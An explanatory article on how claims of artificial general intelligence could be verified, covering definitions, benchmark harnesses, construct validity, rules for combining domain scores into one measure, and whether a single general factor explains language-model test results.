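# Verifying claims of artificial general intelligence: measuring generality and detecting drift when the domain changes

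## What does it mean to verify a claim of artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. People disagree about which tasks count, how well the system must do them and which humans it must match, so they can reach opposite conclusions about whether the same system is AGI.

OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified and specified no definition, test or threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials, as Business Standard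 pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The available material therefore consists of one executive's opinion and a long table of test scores.

### What a testable claim contains

Verifying a claim means checking it with a procedure that could have gone against it, and that people with no stake in the answer could repeat. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, puts the point about failure in one line: "A definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed". Not every use of the word needs this much rigour. A forecaster can work with a definition that merely follows some measurable trend, and a regulator who wants early warning may prefer one that goes off too soon. But a contract or a law that takes effect when AGI arrives needs a yes or a no. To get one, the claim needs:

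1. A definition, which settles what kind of achievement counts. Paid work, mental ability and speed of learning are the main candidates.
2. A list of domains, or a rule for drawing them from a larger population. A domain is a group of tasks that draw on the same knowledge or skill, such as algebra, contract law or image description. If the claimant can choose the list after seeing the scores, the strong domains go in and the weak ones stay out.
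3. A level of performance in each domain.
4. A human comparison group. The median adult, the well-educated adult, the expert in the field and the whole of humanity set very different bars.
5. Test conditions: how much time, which tools, how much memory, and whether anyone may help.
6. A threshold, fixed beforehand, for how many domains the system must pass.
7. A result that would count as failure.

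An invented example of a claim specific enough to verify is: "Working alone, with a web browser and two hours per task, the system scores at or above the median of 100 qualified practitioners in at least 45 of 50 domains, which an outside body drew at random from a published list. If it falls short in six or more, the claim is false." Readers who disagree with these numbers can identify the one they think is wrong, which they can't do with a phrase like "the AGI era" because it sets no specific criteria.

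### Three families of definition

Researchers have proposed a great many definitions. Economic, cognitive and learning definitions matter most here, because people have tried to build tests on each.

Economic definitions of AGI are based on paid work. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Business Standard, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This gives a comparison group (human workers) and a rough threshold (most of the work), but doesn't specify which occupations count, how good the work has to be, or how much money or supervision the system may use. OpenAI has its own benchmark of economically valuable work, GDPval, but TechRepublic noted in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* that the company left it out of Astra's launch materials.

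Cognitive definitions count mental abilities, regardless of their economic value. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require a system to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results, and weight them equally in a total score where 100% means AGI. By their scoring, the 2025 model GPT-5 reached 57%. It earned 10 out of 10 points for mathematics, 10 for reading and writing, 4 for visual processing, and 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to continually learn new information and retain it. A list of scores for each domain is called a capability profile. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their total does not measure economically valuable know-how or directly predict automation.

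Some definitions of AGI are based on how efficiently a system learns something new. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, stored knowledge alone does not qualify a system as AGI. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the goal.

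A system could meet one definition of artificial general intelligence and fail another. One that outperforms people at most paid work but forgets everything overnight, and relies on a file of notes from its owners, could satisfy OpenAI's charter. It would still lose the full tenth of the total score that Hendrycks and colleagues give to memory storage. A system that learns puzzle games quickly but does paid work such as payroll badly would fail the charter's definition, though it could meet one based on learning speed.

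Astra's real scores are uneven in a similar way. In one ARC-AGI-3 setup, it used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels, a very strong result on a test of learning. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, the same model scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step workflows, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. These percentages don't share a scale, and the page gives no human scores for the two office tests, so they cannot show that Astra fails the economic definition. They are still a good reason not to use the ARC result to judge whether Astra meets that definition.

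Aguilera Briones made the comparison more formally, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could pass if superiority on a chosen set of tasks was enough. It failed under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires parity with a well-educated adult across the full cognitive profile, and it also failed when judged on learning. The economic verdict remained open for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour.

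The exercise is limited because one person chose the definitions, scored them and drew the verdicts. The verdicts also don't all concern one system, because the evidence on learning came from entries in a 2025 competition, while the 57% is GPT-5's score. Some of the evidence is out of date. The best of those entries solved 24% of the private problems in ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI now lists Astra at 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, though perhaps not on the same problems. The main point still holds, because a higher score can't determine which definition to use.

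Someone who thinks AGI has arrived can object that strict definitions set an unreasonable bar, because a system that already does most of what an educated adult is paid to do shouldn't also need an adult's long-term memory. This is a strong objection, but it is an argument for the economic definition, so anyone who makes it needs to provide the economic evidence.

### What a score reports

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school math word problems, and an answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly. To run a benchmark, a tester also needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it inputs, tools and memory.

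The harness can greatly change a model's score. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7%. Under the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, its best score was 99.9%. Reasoning effort also matters, and at low effort in the Standard harness Astra scored 17.5%. Its scores on this one benchmark therefore range from 17.5% to 99.9%, so anyone who quotes a single score has also chosen a harness and an effort setting.

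After the launch, many outlets misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the Standard harness. OpenAI had disclosed in a footnote that Astra's figure came from a different harness. The Next Web, which had published the comparison itself, corrected it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump.

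A human baseline is the result that a stated group of people achieves on the same tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among the players who completed each level. This baseline is harder to beat than a median over everyone who tried, because it excludes people who never finished the level. Testing only puzzle champions would presumably make it harder still. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats Astra's runs with a code sandbox as a separate condition.

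A snapshot test measures a system once, in one condition, and the tester reports the result as the system's ability. Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is a snapshot score. It doesn't show how the model would do on the same problems after hours of drafting contracts. OpenAI adds that its table shows the highest score at any effort setting, and that it tested its models in its research environment or through its programming interface, where output may differ slightly from what people get in ChatGPT.

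### Construct validity

A benchmark can be well run and carefully scored but still lack construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for benchmarks as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. The paper splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is exact match. A high score supports a claim about reasoning only to the extent that answering the problems correctly requires reasoning.

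The gap exists because nobody observes an ability directly. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, treats a cognitive ability as a property of an individual that lets it perform well over a range of tasks. A tester infers that property from performance on some tasks, and the inference can be wrong for ordinary reasons. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles large numbers. A benchmark may also require answers in a rigid format, so that a model that can solve a problem loses the point because of formatting.

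A model can also score well on a test because it remembers the answers. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version. The newer targets may simply be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the model had memorised the older ones. Still, a reader who saw only the 100% would badly overestimate Astra's skill.

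Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, 32% included a human baseline for comparison, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate, since reviewers agreed only moderately on the papers that two of them read.

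It is especially hard to show that a test measures AGI, because "general intelligence" is about the broadest property a test could claim to measure. Borrowing tests from human psychology is of limited help. Aguilera Briones notes that a century of use on people shows that testers can repeat the procedure reliably, but does not show that the same items measure the same property in a machine. For example, a person who recites a story word for word the next day must have stored it, whereas a model might still have the full text in its input. ARC Prize, whose benchmark has "AGI" in its name, declined to call Astra AGI on the grounds that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world.

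### Three claims under one name

The sentence "this system is AGI" can assert three things, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

The most modest claim of artificial general intelligence is that a system scores high in many domains. A capability profile can establish this if it comes with the harness, the human baseline and some reason to think the tests are valid. The work is laborious but needs no new ideas. The claim covers only the tested domains.

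A bolder claim is that the system would do well in domains nobody has tested, which is most of what the word "general" adds. Supporting this claim requires an inference from the tested domains to the untested ones, and the strength of that inference depends on how the tested domains were chosen. Twenty high scores are much weaker evidence if the company picked the benchmarks than if an outsider drew them at random. Aguilera Briones accepts two ways for a definition to require real breadth. It can fix the domains before anyone sees results, or it can require transfer to conditions for which the system had no preparation. ARC-AGI-3 takes the second approach, but only within one kind of game.

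The last claim is that the ability lasts when conditions change, such as when the session gets longer, the developer updates the model, or a user moves it from one kind of work to another (a domain transition). Suppose a system scores 90 in both contract law and algebra, each tested in a fresh session with no earlier conversation, memory or files. After three hours of algebra, it scores 70 in contract law. The original capability profile is still correct for fresh sessions, but an employer who used it to predict performance during a working day would overestimate the system's contract law score by 20 points after the algebra. This fall from the system's own earlier level is drift, which is a different defect from having been poor at contract law all along.

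A system can meet one of these claims without meeting the others. A chess program can play at the same strength for years but do nothing else. A system could also pass in every listed domain, but only in fresh sessions. OpenAI's published scores for Astra are mostly evidence for the most modest claim, that it scores well across a number of domains. A user who takes up Brockman's invitation to decide about AGI probably has a stronger claim in mind, that a system can take any job, in any order, and do the tenth as well as the first.

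## How is ability across many domains combined into a score?

Someone has to choose a rule for turning the scores in a capability profile into a yes or a no. Most people use an average. This becomes a problem when some of the scores are close to zero, as they are in every profile that researchers have drawn up from the full range of human abilities.

### The ten-domain score

Hendrycks and colleagues score each of ten domains out of 10 and add the scores. They divide each domain's points among narrower abilities in fixed shares. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation (inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback).

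| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and altering text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
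| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain score is also a sum, so it can hide gaps in specific abilities. GPT-5 scored 6 points for auditory processing, with full marks for speech recognition and 2 out of 3 for its voice, but nothing for telling speech sounds apart, keeping a rhythm or judging music. Its 4 points for memory retrieval all came from fluency, and it scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements). It scored zero for memory storage on questions that most adults would find easy, such as how the draft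 novel they read yesterday ended.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their test as a collection of task specifications rather than a dataset. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. The definition is hard to game because there is no fixed set of questions for a company to train its model on. Two graders can also reach different totals for the same system, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept. This variation is tolerable for a research estimate, but a contract that pays out at 100% would need a fixed set of items and a named grader.

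Aguilera Briones rates the definition highly for breadth because psychologists had already settled the list of domains. The weights, the adaptation of human tests to machines and the certification of results lack that independent origin. The definition also leaves open whether a system that performs only when prompted qualifies.

Nobody appears to have published a ten-domain score for any model newer than GPT-5, including GPT-6 Astra. On 19 August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) took its machine scores from the same table. The 57% is the score for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, so it would be a mistake to quote it as AI's current level.

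### What an average hides

Averaging allows high scores in some domains to offset a missing ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could total 90% while scoring zero on memory storage, and that this kind of amnesia would severely limit what it can do. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also objects to the equal weights, because 90% on speed earns 9 points even if the system retains nothing. Reynolds would instead give more weight to the most central domains.

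The rule for combining domain scores can change which system ranks higher. Suppose hypothetical system A scores 60 in each of five domains, and system B scores 90, 90, 90, 20 and 10. Both have a mean of 60, but B ranks higher by median and A ranks higher by minimum score.

| Rule | Calculation for B | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (90 + 90 + 90 + 20 + 10) / 5 | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | fifth root of 90 × 90 × 90 × 20 × 10 | 60 | about 43 |
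| Harmonic mean | 5 / (1/90 + 1/90 + 1/90 + 1/20 + 1/10) | 60 | about 27 |
| Minimum | the lowest score | 60 | 10 |

With a pass mark of 50, A passes under every rule and B passes only under the arithmetic mean. Each of these rules, including the arithmetic mean, is correct for some way of using the system. This is easiest to see if a score of 60 in a domain means that the system completes 60% of the tasks in that domain.

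Suppose that tasks arrive in equal numbers from all five domains, and each task needs only one of them. Both systems then complete 60% of the work, which is the arithmetic mean of each system's scores. An employer who can send the other tasks to somebody else may well prefer B, since its failures are easier to predict. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) defends adding skills up like this on philosophical grounds. It argues that human expertise is largely brittle, domain-specific pattern recognition, so a large enough collection of separate narrow experts would count as general intelligence. The argument removes the need for a unifying ability behind the scores, but it doesn't justify ignoring a zero for memory, because the collection still has to contain that skill.

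Suppose a job needs one success in every domain, with no second attempts. If successes are independent, A finishes the job 7.8% of the time (0.6 to the fifth power) and B 1.5%. The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as these products, so it suits work that draws on several abilities at once.

If the system may instead retry each part until it succeeds, A needs about 8.3 attempts on average and B about 18.3. Dividing the number of parts, five, by the average number of attempts gives 60% for A and 27% for B, the harmonic means. The harmonic mean suits someone who cares about total time or cost, provided the system or its user can tell when an attempt has failed.

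The minimum suits a user who can't predict which domain will come next and wants a guarantee. But progress outside the weakest domain doesn't raise it. B could improve from 90 to 100 in three domains and still score 10.

Another method is to count the domains in which a system reaches a set level, as in the claim "the median practitioner or better in 45 of 50 domains". This avoids averaging, but the result depends heavily on the level chosen. At a level of 50, system A passes in five domains and system B in three, so A ranks higher. At a level of 80, B still passes in three but A passes in none, so B ranks higher.

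Much of the disagreement about averages is therefore about what work the system is supposed to do. Whole jobs require abilities to work together, so anyone who claims that a system can take over whole jobs should accept a scoring rule that penalizes gaps in ability.

### The coherence measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, doesn't choose between these rules but averages over a range of them. All of the rules in the table belong to one family, the generalized means:

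$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score in domain $i$, $n$ is the number of domains, and $p$ controls how much a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean and $p = -1$ the harmonic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity it approaches the minimum. A profile with equal scores in every domain, like A's, has the same combined score at every $p$, while an uneven profile's combined score falls as $p$ decreases.

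The coherence score is the average height of this curve between $p = -1$ and $p = 1$:

$$\text{Coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

System A gets 60 and system B gets about 43. For the real models, Fourati used the ten domain scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. The arithmetic mean of GPT-5's scores is 58%, one point above the 57% in the Hendrycks table.

| | $p=1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0$ | $p=-0.5$ | $p=-1$ | Coherence score |
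|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati justifies the measure by arguing that abilities depend on one another. People use working memory to reason and learn by storing what they have worked out, and complex engineered systems are often limited by their weakest part. He concludes that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain. He stops at $p = -1$ because lower values make the result depend almost entirely on the weakest score.

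The measure is useful for showing developers which missing ability holds a system back most. Fourati simulated a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except that it scores 30% for memory storage. By the formula, its arithmetic mean rises only from 58% to 61%, while its coherence score more than doubles, to about 55%.

As a measure of how close a system is to AGI, though, the 24% is fragile, because it depends heavily on how zero scores are handled. A true zero makes $M_p$ equal to zero or undefined for every $p$ at or below 0, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of 10⁻⁶, which, judging by the results in the table, means one millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1% of full marks, GPT-5's geometric mean rises from 16% to about 39%, and its coherence score from 24% to about 36%. A test of a few hundred questions could show that a model's success rate is below 1%, but showing that it is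 as low as one in a million would take a million questions or more, so no ordinary test could justify the smaller floor.

The score also depends on the range of $p$ used for averaging. GPT-5's curve is practically zero for most negative values of $p$, so nearly half of the interval adds almost nothing to the average. Averaging from 0 to 1 instead would give a score of about 46%.

How the domains are divided may matter even more. Psychologists' lists of broad abilities have often treated long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them separately. If the two were one domain, GPT-5 would score 20% in it and would no longer have a zero in its profile. With no change in what the model can do, its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to over 50%.

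Splitting the domains more finely lowers the score. Fourati recalculated the scores inside each domain with geometric means, and GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70% to 19% because the model had scored zero for adaptation. He takes this as a sign that even 24% is too generous. It could equally be a sign that strict scoring rules stop making sense when the list of abilities gets long, since few people would conclude that a professor lacks general intelligence because she is tone-deaf.

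Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2 (about 18% for the Pro version and 10% for the model at high effort), and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning questions. These matches are weak support, since by the same reasoning Astra's 95% on ARC-AGI-2 would put it 95% of the way to AGI. A benchmark percentage depends on how hard its makers made the problems, so there's no reason to expect it to equal a share of general intelligence.

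The formula works on any set of scores, not only those from the ten domains. Fourati applied it to 17 published benchmarks for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and two other models from 2025, and found that models with similar averages could differ sharply in coherence. This is a reason to report the curve, or preferably the profile, next to any average. The analysis doesn't extend the ten-domain results to newer models, because a company picked the 17 benchmarks for a product launch and they don't cover the same abilities.

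### Breadth as a separate scale

Means merge two questions, how well a system performs and across how many domains. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, keep them apart. Their scheme is a grid. One side measures performance against people, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the steps:

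- Emerging: somewhat better than an unskilled human.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.

The grid also has two columns, narrow and general. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo are at the virtuoso level in the narrow column. *AGI Defined* reported at the time that Morris and colleagues put the large multimodal models of 2023 in the general column, as "emerging AGI". No system had reached the expert or virtuoso level in that column.

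The grid can show that a system is superb but narrow, or broad but mediocre, which a single number can't. But it measures breadth crudely, as either narrow or general, and a medical model that answers most questions passably and clinical questions expertly fits neither category. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* adds a "specialized generalist" category between the two, with the medical model MedGemini as an example. The 2023 ratings are now out of date, since the models they describe are several generations old.

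*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the two columns with five degrees of generality, designed for AI agents (systems that take actions towards a goal rather than only answering questions). Agents at the bottom specialise in particular tasks. Agents at the low degrees can sense and act on their surroundings, but only within one domain, while general-purpose agents at the top can shift between domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as one of several properties that matter for governance, along with the complexity of the goals an agent can handle.

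Five degrees are better than two, but the scale still mixes breadth with other things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel associate the middle of the range with agents that can plan and act over many steps, which an agent can do within a single domain. For example, a program that schedules deliveries for a warehouse may plan hundreds of steps ahead but be unable to do anything else. The scale also describes its top degree without specifying how to test for it. To place an agent there, someone would have to watch it shift between domains and measure how well it works afterwards.

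### DeepMind's framework of 2026

DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) gives a more detailed proposal, which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these eight.

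Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, using private questions that an independent party has audited. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. They also estimate the uncertainty, since a model's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task.

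Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that's what people will use. But if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. Giving the human participants the same search tools makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure what the system remembers.

DeepMind's framework has no total score, but in practice it applies a minimum rule, since Burnell and colleagues state that a system lagging behind humans in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. They describe a system above the human median in all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real-world settings. They describe one at the 99th percentile in all ten as able to match almost anyone in the sample, although they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from that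 result.

Beating the median in all ten faculties is much harder than it sounds. If the ten abilities were unrelated in people, only about one person in a thousand would do it (1/2 to the tenth power is 1/1,024). Human abilities are related, so the real share is larger. But even if every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, with normally distributed scores, only one person in eleven would pass. A system could therefore fail this test and still be more evenly capable than most of the adults in the comparison group. Anyone who sets such a threshold should first report how many of the human participants pass it.

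The framework doesn't seem to have produced a full profile of any real system yet. The profiles in the paper are of three hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that existing benchmarks aren't good enough to fill in real ones, with large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to fill those gaps, with results due on 1 June. Entrants had to build a test for one of those four faculties or for executive functions. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one individual's entry, a benchmark for executive functions, but this is not a DeepMind measurement.

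### Is a list of human abilities right for machines?

Both ten-part lists come from the study of people. The argument for this is that humans are the only example of general intelligence anyone can examine, and that if AGI means matching humans, the list has to be of human abilities. Such a list also allows a direct comparison, because people can take the same tests.

The two lists differ, even though both groups started from research on human cognition. Mathematics makes up a tenth of the total for Hendrycks and colleagues but isn't a separate faculty in DeepMind's list. Speed makes up another tenth, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out of DeepMind's ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and would measure it separately. A system with no social understanding would fail one of DeepMind's ten faculties, but in the ten-domain score it would lose only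 the 2 points for theory of mind and a few scattered among other domains. The choice of list can therefore determine whether a given weakness is disqualifying or minor, even before anyone chooses a rule for combining the scores.

Both lists also leave things out. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* compares the ten domains with a standard list of sixteen broad human abilities and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch and movement. They did so to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. That's reasonable for a cognitive definition, but a score of 100% wouldn't show that a system could do physical tasks such as cooking dinner or repairing a boiler.

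Some machine abilities don't fit well on a list of human abilities. Burnell and colleagues mention that AI systems can perceive with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and can generate images directly. Reading also works differently for machines. People take in text through sight or touch, while a language model receives it as tokens, which are chunks of text converted into numbers. The model can skip recognising letters on a page, but it may struggle to spell a word it understands. Burnell and colleagues expect some parts of human cognition to prove irrelevant to machines, and they call their list a starting point.

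A more serious worry is what a score shows about the machine that earned it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) examines Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts human choices well, and its developers proposed it as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues tested other language models on one of the experiments, a two-step decision task. These models had no special training on the task and only looked up a description of its structure, but they came about as close to human behaviour as Centaur did. Matching people's answers is therefore poor evidence that a model shares their mental processes.

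This finding doesn't invalidate the scores. DeepMind's framework explicitly concerns what a system can do, not how it does it, and an employer may not care about the mechanism either. But the finding weakens the case for using a score to infer abilities the tasks didn't test, since a machine may pass a test by a method that helps with nothing else.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents, describe a possible example in spatial reasoning. According to research they cite, agents trained at one physical scale fail at another, so an agent trained for surgical stitching would fail at planning a city. If this is right, a single score for "spatial ability" would be an average of separate skills.

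Psychologists derived the Cattell-Horn-Carroll domains from which test scores rise and fall together across large numbers of people. A list of domains for machines would need the same kind of evidence from machines, whose scores may not fall into the same groups.

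## Does one general ability explain the scores?

Researchers have looked for groups of related abilities in language models' test scores and mostly found one big group instead of ten. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single number accounts for much of the difference between models. Statisticians call this number a general factor. If it measured a real ability inside each model, a tester could estimate that ability from a few tests and predict the scores on the rest.

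### How a general factor comes out of test scores

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence to explain it, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The calculation works the same way for people and for models:

1. Make a table with a row for each system and a column for each test.
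2. Rescale the columns so that every test has the same average and the same spread.
3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help (at least along a straight line).
4. Find the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much as possible of the differences between systems. The percentage it captures is its share of the variance.

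Step 4 describes principal component analysis. Factor analysis proper is a close relative that sets aside whatever each test doesn't share with the others, so percentages from the two methods aren't strictly comparable. The number of tests matters too. If every pair among $K$ tests has the same positive correlation $r$, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

Five tests with correlations of 0.7 give a share of 76%. Five unrelated tests still give 20%.

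"Variance" here means differences between systems, so the analysis can't detect an ability that every system lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage in the ten-domain score. A memory test on which every model scores zero has no variance, so it would drop out of the analysis. The general factor could then look very strong even if none of the models could store long-term memories.

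### The factor in language models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) is an early study that was later updated with scores from March 2024. Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies from a public collection of 3,862 models and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

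Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower abilities under the general factor, but that statistical model failed and they found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading. They refused to call the general factor AGI. None of their tests covered spatial ability, and they thought the scores might reflect achievement (what an AI model has learned in training) more than intelligence. The choice of tests probably inflated the factor, because nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

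Newer studies find an even stronger factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores. The paper treats this partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variance across five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, though only 19 models had scores on all five.

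### What else could produce it

Among children aged 6 to 16, scores in spelling, the long jump and the piano will correlate because older children tend to do better at all three. Factor analysis would find a general factor in these scores, but it would mostly reflect age.

Release date plays a similar role for language models. Krakauer found that it accounted for 47 to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. When he removed the trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. That is still high, so the improvement in newer models doesn't fully explain the factor.

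But controlling for release date doesn't remove differences in size and training budget between models from the same month. Among Ilić and Gignac's models, the number of parameters (the values adjusted in training) correlated with the general factor at 0.54. Companies also train on much of the same internet text and tune their models for the same well-known benchmarks. Any of this could raise scores together without a single underlying ability. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar point about people. If tests draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities, their scores will correlate, and the general factor will summarise the scores without causing them.

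The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer split the models by period and analysed four benchmarks. The first component's share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next few months, and 64% from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The last group has only four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance. When he pooled all the models, the share stayed above 90%, but pooling very weak and very strong models can hide how models from the same period differ.

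After Krakauer removed the general factor, competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, while most other pairs correlated negatively. He interprets this as specialisation beneath the general factor. The pairings may be real, but the negative correlations are weak evidence of specialisation. When five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, their remainders must add up to almost zero, which forces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

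Even if the factor does come from one real ability, it doesn't show that a model keeps its level when the domain changes. For example, three models might score 50, 70 and 90 in contract law, and each might score about the same in algebra as in law. If a session of algebra then lowers each model's law score by 20 points, all three have become much worse at law. But the correlation between law and algebra stays the same, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't affect a correlation. The general factor is therefore just as strong as before.

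### Models and benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, takes the idea of one dimension and turns it into a ruler. It gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, in the same units. The expected score is an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

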